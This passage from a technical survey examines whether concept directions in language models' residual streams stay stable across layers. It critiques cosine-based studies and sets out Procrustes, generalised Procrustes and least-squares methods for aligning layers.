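$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_l^{+} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_l^{-}\right)}}.$$

This score often has more than one peak when plotted against depth. Cutting the curve at the low points between peaks divides the network into segments, with an average of 2.21 segments for each concept in each model. The main statistic is the absolute cosine between the displacements at a segment's first and last layers, averaged over a concept's segments.

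Its mean of 0.285 is close to its median of 0.292. Of the 493 concept-model pairs, 91.5% fall below 0.5 and 15.4% fall below 0.1. Model averages range from 0.103 for GPT-2 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B. Among the concepts, formality and credibility change least. The direction can turn a good deal between neighbouring layers, with the cosine averaging 0.62 at the sharpest step.

For comparison, Henry split each concept's sentence pairs in half, estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, and took the cosine between the two estimates. Across seven models, this cosine ranged from 0.966 to 0.975, with a mean of 0.970. On this evidence, estimation noise is far too small to lower the cosine between layers to 0.285 if the direction were fixed.

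But this check used the layer where the classes separate best, as Henry acknowledges, and directions from a segment's first layer should be noisier. How much noisier would they have to be? Suppose the true displacement has length 1 and the estimation error has expected squared length $c/n$ for $n$ sentence pairs. Two independent estimates then have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n}.$$

Henry reports fits of this curve with a median $c$ of 3.3 in GPT-2 and 49 in Gemma-2-2b. If a fixed direction were to give a cosine of 0.285 between the two ends of a segment, the squared length of the error at the first layer would have to be about eleven times that of the displacement. With 250 pairs, that requires a $c$ of nearly 2,800.

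This much noise would be implausible in the middle of a network, but it is less implausible at the very start. The segments cover the model's full depth, so a concept's first segment begins at the first layer, where the final token may carry almost no trace of the concept yet. Henry describes the direction as undefined or noisy before the classes begin to separate. The last segment always ends at the final layer, where Belrose and colleagues often saw sharp changes in covariance. Part of the low average may therefore come from unusual layers at both ends of the network. Split-half cosines at the first layer of each segment would show how large that part is, and Henry notes that the stored data is enough to compute them.

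The 598 boundaries between segments exclude the two ends of the networks. At these boundaries, the cosine between the last layer of one segment and the layer right after it averages 0.828. This is well below the 0.970 for directions one layer apart, so some of the change is probably real. The comparison is still imperfect, because segments meet where the classes separate least clearly.

The average also depends on where the curves are cut into segments. Longer segments have lower cosines (the correlation with length is −0.53), so cutting the same curves more finely would make the directions look more stable even though the models were unchanged. Weighting every segment equally, instead of every concept-model pair, raises the mean to 0.342. The size of the sharpest single-layer step barely correlates with segment length (−0.07), so it is the safer figure to compare between models.

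Henry also cautions about the word "rotation". Each layer's direction is a separate estimate, so nobody has observed a single vector turning from layer to layer. The cosines are also absolute values, so they don't show when a direction reverses.

### Decay with distance in the risk-taking study

Comparing layers a fixed distance apart avoids the problem of segments. Kocielnik and colleagues compared each of their risk-taking vectors with its own version at other layers in the middle of four models. The models have 28 to 34 layers and come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. The vectors had been built in nine ways, which ranged from using instructions such as "Take maximum risks" to using personality descriptions that never mention risk.

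The absolute cosine falls from about 0.5 at two layers' distance to near the random level at eight, which is roughly what a steady change per layer would produce. If the cosine between adjacent layers is constant and each layer's change is orthogonal to the earlier directions, the cosines multiply, so 0.5 over two layers becomes $0.5^4 \approx 0.06$ over eight. At a width of 4,096, random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so there would be little similarity left to detect.

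The vector from the model's risk-seeking persona is the exception. Its cosine would have fallen below 0.01 after 14 layers at the same rate of decay, but it was still 0.4 to 0.5 after 14 to 16 layers.

### High cosines over long distances in the chain-of-thought study

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* argues, contrary to Kocielnik and colleagues, that because the residual stream is additive, "directions at different depths live in a shared ...". It computes vectors for whether a response acknowledges a hint, using four kinds of hint that all point to a wrong answer: a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, leaked grading code and an insider tip. Each vector comes from the layer where a probe scored best, so the layer varies by hint. For the professor hint, the paper also computes vectors from three question benchmarks (BBH, GPQA and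 MMLU), separately and pooled.

In Gemma-3 12B, many of these vectors agree closely:

| Vectors compared | Layers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and metadata hints | 15 and 12 | 0.65 |
| Professor and insider hints | 15 and 41 | 0.82 |
| Metadata and insider hints | 12 and 41 | 0.49 |
| Grading-code hint and each other hint | 7 and 12, 15 or 41 | −0.20 to −0.13 |
| Professor hint, GPQA and MMLU | 15 and 10 | 0.78 |
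| Professor hint, GPQA and pooled data | 15 and 27 | 0.91 |
| Professor hint, BBH and each other set | 3 and 10, 15 or 27 | 0.04 to 0.17 |

The hint and the layer both change in the first four rows, so none of those cosines measures the effect of depth alone. A high value is still informative, because it shows that the vectors are similar despite both differences. The vectors 26 layers apart have a higher cosine than the two that are three layers apart, so distance in depth cannot be the main factor determining these values. The cosine of 0.91 comes closest to comparing one concept across layers, though the pooled data include the GPQA examples, which must raise it somewhat.

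The low values all involve layers 3 and 7. For the grading-code hint, some evidence suggests that the layer is responsible rather than the hint. When the vectors were built from templated responses and all taken from layer 24, the same hint had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with the other three. The original vectors were built with a different recipe, but the two recipes gave nearly the same direction for the professor hint at layer 15, so the comparison is reasonable. If the layer is responsible, the direction for acknowledging a hint is different in the first few layers and stays similar from about layer 10 to layer 41.

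The same study's two smaller models show no such consistency across hints. In Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for the grading-code and insider hints, from layers 33 and 15, have a cosine of −0.84. Taking the absolute value would have made this look like strong agreement. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the professor vectors from BBH and GPQA have a cosine of only 0.46, even though both come from layer 9. Depth cannot explain that low value, so low cosines between this model's layers are weak evidence of an effect of depth.

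### Single tokens and whole responses

One possible reason that directions changed quickly in two of these studies but held well in the third is that the vectors came from different token positions. Henry read activations at the final token of a sentence, and most vectors in the risk-taking study came from the final token of the prompt. The chain-of-thought vectors in the table are averages over all the tokens of a response, as is the persona vector, the one exception in the risk-taking study.

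This plausibly matters because the stream at a single token also holds information for the model's next prediction, and that information changes from layer to layer as the prediction forms. If the two classes lead to different predictions at that token, the difference of means includes this information. Averaging over hundreds of tokens with different continuations would remove much of it and leave what the tokens have in common, such as a persona or a manner of reasoning.

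No study here tests this explanation, and the smaller models in the chain-of-thought study count somewhat against it, because their vectors were also averaged over responses. A direct test would estimate one concept's direction both ways from the same responses and plot the two cosines against the distance between layers. Until someone does this, claims about how quickly concept directions rotate should specify the token position.

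### What a low cosine can mean

For displacements from the same examples and token position, a short identity separates two things that a low cosine mixes together. Let $v$ be the displacement at the earlier layer and $v'$ the one at the later layer, and define

$$\rho = \frac{v \cdot v'}{\lVert v \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \cos(v, v') = \rho \, \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert v' \rVert}.$$

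The number $\rho$ is the fraction of the original class difference along $v$ that remains at the later layer. It is 1 if the intervening layers do not change that difference and 0 if they remove it.

*New content.* If $\rho = 1$, the original difference is intact and the cosine is low only because later layers have added to it. They can add anything that correlates with the concept in the examples. For instance, once a model has registered that a text is formal, later layers may favour formal words as continuations. The difference of means at a late layer will then include a component for those words. The model still represents formality along the original direction, and a monitor that uses this direction can still detect it, provided the spread within each class has not grown too much.

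If the cosine is 0.3, $\rho = 0.3$ and the length hasn't changed, the concept has moved. Most of the original difference is gone and something else has replaced it, so an early-layer monitor would lose most of its signal at the later layer.

Either result can also come from poor estimates. In Gemma-2-2b, Henry found a split-half cosine of only 0.760 at a single layer, even though a trained probe classified held-out examples almost as well as one in GPT-2, so the information was present. Gemma-2-2b spreads each concept's contrast over many more axes than the other families do, and averaging over 250 pairs does not estimate that direction precisely. Without the split-half check, a researcher comparing two layers of this model would report a rotation that was partly sampling error.

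The published cosines are not enough to distinguish the first two cases, because $\rho$ requires the vectors' original lengths, and both Henry and Kocielnik et al. scaled their vectors to unit length at each layer. If added content alone explains the decay in the risk-taking study, each displacement must double in length every two layers, growing by a factor of 16 over eight layers and about 1,000 over twenty. Anyone with the unscaled vectors could check this in minutes.

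Some indirect evidence comes from interventions. In three models, Henry removed a concept's direction at the end of its earlier segments and measured how well the classes separated at the end of its last one. Separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, with average reductions of 15% to 40% depending on the model. At least part of the late class difference therefore depends on the earlier directions, even when they overlap little with the late one. This would happen if later layers read the concept from the old direction and wrote it, or its consequences, along a new one. Henry does not infer a causal order among the segments.

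Henry also tested whether the apparent rotation matters for choosing a layer. In 69.2% of cases, removing directions taken after the rotation had slowed suppressed the concept more at the final layer than removing those from the layer of peak separation. But these directions also came from later layers. Compared with control directions matched for depth and number, they suppressed the concept more in 53.3% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. So despite the low cosines, "settled" directions have not yet shown a practical advantage over others at similar depth.

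### Comparing concepts within each layer

A researcher who suspects that layers use rotated coordinates can avoid comparing them at all. The alternative is to take two concepts, compute their cosine inside layer 10 and again inside layer 20, and compare the two numbers. If a rotation $R$ carries both directions from one layer to the other, it cancels:

$$\cos(Ra, Rb) = \frac{a^\top R^\top R\, b}{\lVert Ra \rVert \, \lVert Rb \rVert} = \cos(a, b).$$

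This comparison doesn't require knowing $R$. With $k$ concepts, each layer has $k(k-1)/2$ cosines between pairs of concept directions. If these all match exactly between the two layers, some rotation (possibly with a reflection) maps the whole first set of directions onto the second.

Kocielnik and colleagues compared their nine constructions using cosines between directions from the same layer. In a regression on 1,296 of these cosines, the method families of the two directions explained 60% of the variation, relative depth explained 4.5%, and the model explained 0.6%.

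Their own figures only partly fit the idea of a rotating frame. A common rotation would keep the cosine between any two vectors from the same layer constant across depth, but cosines between task-instruction vectors rose by about 0.36 over half the network's depth. Those between self-report vectors rose at almost the same rate. Vectors from methods in the same family grew more similar over the first half of the layers, and then their similarity levelled off. The cosines that stayed flat were mostly those between different families, which were close to zero throughout. These flat cosines are weak evidence of preserved structure, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal whether or not a rotation connects the layers.

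Their justification for averaging cosines within layers has a similar problem. They argue that averaging each vector over layers first would destroy the relationship between two concepts, since it combines nearly orthogonal vectors. This does not generally follow if each layer applies the same rotation to both concepts. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors and each of $L$ layers applies its own unrelated rotation to both. In the inner product of the two sums over layers, the terms between different layers nearly vanish, and the $L$ terms within layers add up to $L\,(a \cdot b)$. Each sum has length about $\sqrt{L}$, so their cosine is still about $a \cdot b$. The roughly eightfold gap they found between the two ways of averaging must therefore have another source. One possibility is that the cosines change sign from layer to layer, which taking absolute values would hide.

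Within-layer comparison also does not cancel anything the layers add to both concepts. If layer 15 adds the same vector to both displacements, for example because both sets of positive examples lead to longer answers, the concepts will look more alike at layer 20 even though neither has lost its original direction. More generally, the method tests whether concepts keep their relations to one another, which they can do even if they all change together. It also cannot convert a layer-10 vector for use at layer 20, because that requires finding the rotation itself.

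## Aligning layers with a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis is the standard way to find a rotation between two layers. It finds the rotation that brings the activations of the same tokens at the two layers as close together as possible. In a plain residual network, the layers already share their axes, so this rotation describes how the layers in between changed the residual stream on average, rather than correcting for an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

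### The orthogonal Procrustes problem

Run $n$ tokens of ordinary text through the model and record their activations at both layers. Stack the layer-10 activations as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ and the layer-20 activations as the rows of $Y$, so that row $i$ of each matrix belongs to the same token. Then centre both matrices by subtracting the average row, which keeps the mean offset out of the fit. The Procrustes map is the solution of

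$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2 .$$

An orthogonal $Q$ does not change the size of $X$, so the error expands to

$$\lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y),$$

and only the last term depends on $Q$. The data enter it through the $d \times d$ cross-covariance matrix $C = X^\top Y$ (leaving out a factor of $1/n$). Its singular value decomposition is $C = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $\sigma_i$. Substituting this gives

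$$\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top U \Sigma V^\top) = \sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii}, \qquad Z = V^\top Q^\top U .$$

$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when $Z$ is the identity, which means

$$Q = U V^\top .$$

A displacement $v$ from layer 10 becomes $Q^\top v$ (transposed because the activations are rows), and the aligned comparison is $\cos(Q^\top v, v')$. Probes transform the same way because $Q$ is a rotation.

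The method's main assumption is that layer 20 has the same internal geometry as layer 10 in a different orientation. The map preserves all lengths and angles, so the fit can't be exact otherwise. If growth in the stream's norm multiplies $Y$ by a constant, the leftover error increases but $Q$ doesn't change.

Some papers use "rotation" or "Procrustes" in a different sense. *Representations in Motion* (2026) measures the cosine between two directions at the same layer, and uses "rotation" for the largest drop in that cosine from an early layer to a late one. Rotating the whole residual stream would leave the cosine unchanged. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) scores neighbouring layers with a generalised Procrustes similarity that allows any linear map, so a high score does not show that the layers differ by a rotation.

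### How much data the fit needs

A $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, or about 8.4 million at a width of 4,096. Determining the map uniquely requires at least $d + 1$ tokens, because with $n$ centred tokens $C$ has rank at most $n - 1$. With fewer tokens, some singular values are zero and the matching columns of $U$ and $V$ are arbitrary, so where the map sends those directions depends on the software used.

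A concept dataset is usually far too small to determine a full rotation. Henry's 250 sentence pairs, for example, provide 500 final-token activations. At a width of 4,096, these would constrain the rotation in at most 499 directions and leave it arbitrary in the other 3,597.

Even above the limit, the rotation is poorly estimated along directions in which the activations vary little. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), which fits rotations between the activations for different prompts, checks for this by counting the singular values of $C$ that exceed 1% of the largest. The count is a rough estimate of how many dimensions contribute to the fit.

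The size of the fitted rotation can also be misleading. Its distance from the identity is

$$\lVert Q - I \rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q},$$

and for a random orthogonal matrix the trace is close to zero, so the distance is about $\sqrt{2d}$. In the 500-sentence example, the arbitrary part alone would typically produce a distance of 85 out of a random level of 90.5, even if the 499 determined directions did not turn at all. Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, split each transition between layers into a rotation and a non-rigid remainder in six instruction-tuned models. They caution that their rotation sizes may sit at this random level and not measure anything the models learned.

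### Why the concept must stay out of the fit

Suppose someone fits a rotation that carries the concept direction at layer 10 onto the one at layer 20, and then reports a cosine of 1 after alignment. This result is guaranteed. For any two different unit vectors $v$ and $v'$, the matrix

$$I - 2\,\frac{(v - v')(v - v')^\top}{\lVert v - v' \rVert^2}$$

is orthogonal and sends $v$ to $v'$. It would do the same for "formal" at layer 10 and "French" at layer 20.

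Using more concepts only partly guards against a spurious fit. The vectors for twenty unrelated concepts at layer 10 have pairwise cosines near zero, as do those for twenty other concepts at layer 20, so some rotation will align the two sets almost perfectly. A meaningful test therefore fits $Q$ on ordinary text and applies it to concept vectors not used in the fit.

Holding out *tokens* is not always enough, as a study of logical reasoning illustrates. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained 8-layer models, 256 wide, to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The input vector for each token is the sum of an embedding for the token and embeddings for its roles, such as "rule" or "conclusion", so the true role directions at the input are known. The cosine similarity between the hidden states and these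 directions fell with depth. They then fitted a rotation from each layer back to the input on a calibration set, applied it to separate validation data and recovered much of the lost similarity.

They interpret this as the representation space rotating from layer to layer. But the role embeddings are part of every input vector, and the fit maximises the agreement between the rotated states and those input vectors. The role embeddings therefore influenced the fit, even though the validation tokens were held out. The recovery shows that the roles are still linearly readable in later layers. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the residual stream rotated with them, which one could test by removing the role directions from the calibration data.

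### Rotation and new writing

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured how much of the change between layers is a rotation. Oskin trained nine models of the GPT-2 small type (12 layers, width 768) from different random seeds and took the measurements on the five that trained successfully.

From layer 8 to layer 11, the best-fitting rotation explains 0.38 of the change, 64% of the resulting state is orthogonal to the rotated input, and the norm grows by a factor of 1.74. From layer 1 to layer 6, the corresponding figures are 0.33, 81% and 1.59. Because 0.33 and 81% add up to more than 1, they cannot be fractions of the same total. As a control, Oskin inserted a fixed rotation between two layers, and the method recovered it with a score of 1.00.

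Growth in the state's length cannot by itself explain scores this low. If the state at layer 11 were exactly a rotated copy of the state at layer 8, scaled up by a factor of 1.74, a rotation without rescaling would still reach an $R^2$ of 0.82. Oskin also found no rotation when fitting each of 44 common token types separately. Even the most promising types, mostly function words and punctuation, averaged an $R^2$ of only 0.20.

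Yet the same models do quite well on the concept test. Oskin fitted a rotation between adjacent layers on about 250,000 token activations, more than 300 per dimension, and applied it to concept directions not used in the fit. The rotation predicted their arrangement in the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for leaving the directions unrotated.

These results are compatible because they concern different things. Suppose a layer turns the stream and also writes new content $n$, so that $h' = Q^\top h + n$. Averaging over the examples with and without a concept and subtracting gives

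$$v' = Q^\top v + (\bar n^{+} - \bar n^{-}).$$

If the new content has the same average in both classes, it cancels in the difference between classes, and the rotation maps the displacement exactly, however large $n$ is for individual tokens. For example, if the new content is uncorrelated with the old and has twice its variance, the rotation would explain only a third of the variance in the later state but all of the change in the concept direction. The low scores also span several layers, while the 0.93 spans one.

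Direct comparison already works fairly well for neighbouring layers of this model. It gives an $R^2$ of 0.76 without a rotation, and the rotation raises this to 0.93, removing about 70% of the remaining error. For two vectors of equal length at an angle $\theta$, using one unchanged to predict the other gives $R^2 = 2\cos\theta - 1$. If lengths change little between adjacent layers, 0.76 therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88, and 0.93 to about 0.97. The cosine of 0.88 fits Oskin's estimate that the concepts turn by 29 degrees per layer, since $\cos 29^\circ = 0.87$.

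The turn would matter more between layers that are further apart, but how much depends on the planes of the successive turns. Three turns of 29 degrees in the same plane leave a vector 87 degrees from its starting direction, a cosine of 0.05. If each turn instead moves the vector at right angles to all earlier directions, the cosines multiply to 0.67. Oskin's 0.93 is for adjacent layers, so it does not show whether one rotation could map the concepts from layer 2 to layer 10.

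### How a residual layer produces a turn

Any rotation must come from what the layer writes to the residual stream. Oskin describes this write with its best linear approximation, $w \approx A h$, so the layer acts as $I + A$. This matrix factors into an orthogonal matrix and a symmetric one that only stretches. If $A$ is symmetric, and not so strongly negative that $I + A$ flips a direction, the orthogonal factor is the identity and there is no rotation. The antisymmetric part of $A$ produces the rotation.

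A two-dimensional case shows the mechanism. Let a layer read the first coordinate and add 0.55 times its value to the second, and read the second and subtract 0.55 times its value from the first. Then

$$I + A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.55 \\ 0.55 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns every vector by 29 degrees and lengthens it by 14%.

In the trained models, the antisymmetric share of $A$ is between 0.675 and 0.687, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix. The rotation therefore needs no special purpose, since it is roughly what one would expect from layers whose reading and writing weights are not tied to each other. Larger models may behave similarly in their early layers. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) examines the derivative of each layer's output with respect to its input in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. According to Oskin's summary,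 this derivative is dominated by rotation in early layers and close to symmetric in late layers.

However, the rotation that Procrustes finds is not always the orthogonal factor of $I + A$. It comes from the cross-covariance, which also depends on how much the activations vary in each direction. Consider a layer that adds half of each coordinate to the other, so that

$$I + A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

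This matrix is symmetric and its orthogonal factor is the identity. But if the first coordinate has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 4.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the Procrustes map is a rotation of 22 degrees. It fits the first coordinate, whose values are large and leak into the second.

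A concept that lies along the second coordinate has displacement $(0, 1)$ before the layer and $(0.5, 1)$ after it, so direct comparison gives a cosine of 0.89. The fitted rotation turns $(0, 1)$ the other way, which lowers the cosine to 0.66. A Procrustes map fitted on ordinary text can therefore make a stable concept look less stable when the concept lies in low-variance directions. Outlier dimensions make this worse, so repeating the fit without them is sensible.

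### The rigid part of each layer's map

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, returns to the question one layer at a time, with the same type of model. For each layer, Oskin fits an unrestricted linear map from the incoming to the outgoing state by least squares, and a rotation by Procrustes. Both maps predict the layer's update, meaning everything it adds to the stream. With $\Delta_p$ for the actual update at token $p$ and $\hat\Delta_p$ for the predicted one, the score on held-out tokens is

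$$s = \left( \frac{\sum_p \langle \Delta_p,\ \hat\Delta_p / \lVert \hat\Delta_p \rVert \rangle^2}{\sum_p \lVert \Delta_p \rVert^2} \right)^{1/2}.$$

The median over layers is 74% for the linear map and 63% for the rotation. The square root makes these percentages look larger than an ordinary share of variance. Squaring them gives about 55% and 40%.

The score also does not penalise a prediction for having the wrong length or sign, because it uses only the line along which the predicted update points. Oskin's fitting formulas do not centre the activations, so part of the score may reflect a constant vector that the layer adds to every token. The share of the update that depends on the input and follows a fixed rotation could therefore be smaller than 0.40.

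The gap between the two maps, which Oskin calls shear, measures how much a layer reshapes the stream beyond rotating it. It is 35 percentage points in the first layer and typically 11 in the others. A variant with a different activation function has the same pattern, with 50 points in the first layer and 11 after it. Shear changes the angles between concepts, which no rotation can do. A rotation is therefore least suitable for comparisons that start from the input to the first layer, where Henry's first segments also begin.

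Oskin presents the later paper as confirming the earlier one, and both find that a fixed rotation accounts for a good part of the change from one layer to the next. They differ in emphasis, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes the rotating frame as nearly rigid, while *Through the Looking Glass* adds that layers also reshape it. The 0.40 figure is close to the earlier 0.38 only by coincidence, because one is a share of a single layer's update and the other is a share of the change over a span of layers. Both papers study small models of one design, trained by one researcher, so their agreement is weak evidence about how a model with 80 layers behaves.

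### From pairs of layers to one coordinate system

A model with 30 layers has 435 pairs of layers, and one could fit a separate rotation for each pair. If layers differed only by rotations, the fitted rotations would all be consistent, so mapping from layer 10 to 15 and then to 20 would give the same result as mapping directly from 10 to 20. With real activations, the two results generally differ.

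Extending the two-dimensional example shows this. Let the activations at layer 1 have equal variance in both coordinates. The next layer stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 3, which gives it variance 9, and the one after that is the symmetric layer from before. The Procrustes map from layer 1 to 2 is the identity, because the stretch involves no rotation. The map from layer 2 to 3 is the rotation of 22 degrees. But a map fitted directly from layer 1 to 3 rotates by only 14 degrees. The same concept vector therefore ends up in directions 8 degrees apart, depending on whether it is mapped through layer 2 or directly to layer 3.

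Generalised Procrustes analysis avoids this by fitting all layers together. It gives each layer a rotation $Q_l$ into a common space and looks for a template $T$ that the rotated activations match as well as possible:

$$\min_{\{Q_l\},\, T} \ \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert X_l Q_l - T \rVert_F^2 .$$

For fixed rotations, the best template is the average of the rotated activations. For a fixed template, finding each $Q_l$ is an ordinary Procrustes problem. The usual algorithm alternates between these two steps until the error stops falling. At the solution, the objective equals the sum of squared differences between the rotated activations of all pairs of layers, divided by $L$, so the method minimises total pairwise disagreement.

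The map from layer $l$ to layer $m$ is now $Q_l Q_m^\top$, and any route gives the same answer because the intermediate rotations cancel:

$$(Q_l Q_k^\top)(Q_k Q_m^\top) = Q_l Q_m^\top .$$

Aligning layers in a common space fits each pair of layers somewhat worse than giving that pair its own rotation. The common space is determined only up to one overall rotation, which does not affect cosines.

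In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) applied the method to models in which a small router at each layer decides which of several feed-forward networks ("experts") process a token. A router responds to only a few directions in the residual stream, about 15 to 61 in most of the models they studied and 63 in one. They described each token by its coordinates along those directions, aligned the coordinates across layers, and tested whether a single linear rule could predict each layer's values from the previous layer's.

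| Model | $R^2$, unaligned | $R^2$, random rotations | $R^2$, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.071 | 0.081 | 0.544 |
| OLMoE | 0.053 | 0.091 | 0.486 |
| Phi-tiny | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.707 |
| IBM shared-expert | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.385 |

The aligned rule reached 79% to 90% of the $R^2$ of rules fitted separately for each layer. When Labzin and colleagues replaced the routing coordinates at layers 9 to 13 of Granite with predicted ones, the model's loss rose by 0.007 with alignment and by 0.112 without it.

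This result is weaker evidence against comparing layers directly than it looks, because the unaligned coordinates come from a separate singular value decomposition of each router's weights, not from the residual stream's own basis. The axes therefore differ from layer to layer, so random rotations do about as well as no alignment. The skip connection allows coordinates to be converted between layers without any fitting. If the columns of $U_l$ are the directions that router $l$ reads, then $U_m^\top U_l$ converts coordinates from layer $l$ to layer $m$ through the shared stream. Labzin and colleagues do not include this conversion among their controls, so their result shows that arbitrary bases need aligning but does not test the stream's own coordinates.

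### Separately trained models as a contrast

Two models trained from different random seeds have no skip path between them, so coordinate 17 of one need not correspond to coordinate 17 of the other. This makes the case for a fitted rotation much stronger than it is between layers of the same model.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a 6-layer model with a width of 512. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one version and applied it to the others. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. From layer 2 onward, the reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After a single Procrustes rotation, the same dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were about as far from the identity as random ones would be, with an average distance of 31.99 compared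 with 32.00.

Even here, the rotation accounted for only part of the difference between the models. McCann also checked whether each dictionary entry was active on the same tokens in both models. The correlation was close to zero before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

Oskin found the same contrast between seeds. After aligning two models by their unembeddings, their concept directions differed by 89.7 degrees on average, about the same as for random orientations, while adjacent layers of a single model differed by 29 degrees. Two checkpoints of the same training run fall in between. For steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia model, McCann's fitted rotation at layer 3 was a distance of 16.81 from the identity, equivalent to turning every direction by about 44 degrees.

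Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested rotations between models that did not even share a language. They took small models, each trained on a single language, and fitted maps between them on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs, keeping another 1,000 for testing. They then scored each map by its squared error and by how often the nearest sentence to a mapped one, measured by cosine, was its translation. These are the averages for the final layer over 36 language pairs:

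| Map | Translation found | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 0.439 |

Rotated activations also changed the models' outputs. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activation for a country, rotated it into another language's model and used it to replace the activation for a different country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. The receiving model's own activations did so in 76% to 98% of cases.

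Zhou and colleagues suggest that the two scores rank the maps differently because the affine map reduces error by rescaling directions unequally, which distorts angles. Least squares shrinks components it cannot predict well. If two sentences share a large predictable component and differ mainly in a less predictable one, the affine map moves them closer together, and their cosine no longer distinguishes them. The rotation keeps them apart but has a larger reconstruction error. When stability is judged by cosines, angles matter, so a lower reconstruction error is not by itself a reason to prefer the affine map.

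## Aligning layers with a regression map

Unlike a rotation, a regression map can stretch, shear and discard directions. It therefore predicts later activations better but is harder to interpret, because it may include computation that the intervening layers perform on the concept.

### The least-squares map

For $n$ tokens of ordinary text with activations $h_l$ and $h_m$ at two layers, the regression map minimises

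$$\frac{1}{n}\sum \lVert h_m - A h_l - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $A$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $b$ is a constant offset and $\alpha \geq 0$ is a ridge penalty, which discourages large entries in $A$. The solution is

$$A = \Sigma_{ml}(\Sigma_l + \alpha I)^{-1}, \qquad b = \mu_m - A\mu_l,$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\mu_m$ are the layers' average activations, $\Sigma_l$ is the covariance at layer $l$ and $\Sigma_{ml}$ is the cross-covariance between the layers. At a width of 4,096, $A$ has about 16.8 million entries. Without the penalty, directions in which the activations barely vary would get very noisy estimates.

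The offset $b$ keeps the layers' averages from distorting $A$. Suppose one coordinate has mean 10 and variance 1, and the layers in between add 5 to it for every token. With an offset, the fitted slope is 1 and $b$ accounts for the 5. Without an offset, the slope has to account for the 5 and rises to about 1.5, so the map would lengthen a displacement along that coordinate by half, even though the layers don't change the displacement.

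In a residual network, $h_m = h_l + s$, where $s$ is everything the intervening layers write. With no penalty, the solution becomes

$$A = I + \Sigma_{sl}\Sigma_l^{-1}.$$

The regression map is the identity plus the best linear prediction, from the old activation, of what the layer adds to it. If a layer is exactly linear, least squares recovers its matrix whatever the variances of the coordinates. It therefore recovers the symmetric layer from the last section correctly, whereas the Procrustes map gave a 22-degree rotation that the layer does not perform.

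The map can also reproduce a shear. For instance, adding half of the second coordinate to the first changes the angle between displacements along those two axes from 90 to 63 degrees. If the layers reliably cancel the stream's component along some direction, the map sends that direction to zero.

### The first comparison with the identity

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted such maps between all pairs of layers in GPT-2 (48 layers, width 1,600) and in BERT (24 layers, width 1,024), which predicts masked words instead of the next word. They fitted the maps without an offset or ridge penalty on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and validated them on 3,000, using one random position from each sentence. They compared these maps with the identity map, which uses the earlier activation unchanged as the prediction of the later one.

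The fitted map predicted later layers better than the identity map did throughout both models, measured by $r^2$ averaged over coordinates. In BERT, the identity map failed completely between most pairs of layers. Yom Din and colleagues conclude that treating all layers as one linear space is a poor approximation.

That conclusion is too strong for concept directions. The $r^2$ of the identity map counts any change in a coordinate's average as error. If a coordinate has variance 1 and the layers add a constant 2 to it, the identity map's $r^2$ is $1 - 4 = -3$, but the differences between class means along that coordinate don't change. Growth in the residual stream's norm also lowers $r^2$ without affecting cosines. BERT is also a post-norm model, so direct comparison is less justified for it than for GPT-2.

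The maps also improved predictions of the models' output. Yom Din and colleagues mapped intermediate activations to the final layer, decoded them, and checked whether the top token matched the model's top choice. In GPT-2, the fitted map was more accurate than the identity by over 20 percentage points at every layer up to the 44th. In BERT's first ten layers, the identity almost never produced the model's top token. When they inspected the top five tokens for 50 sentences at every layer of BERT, 85.4% of the fitted map's tokens were plausible in context, compared with 52.8% of the identity's.

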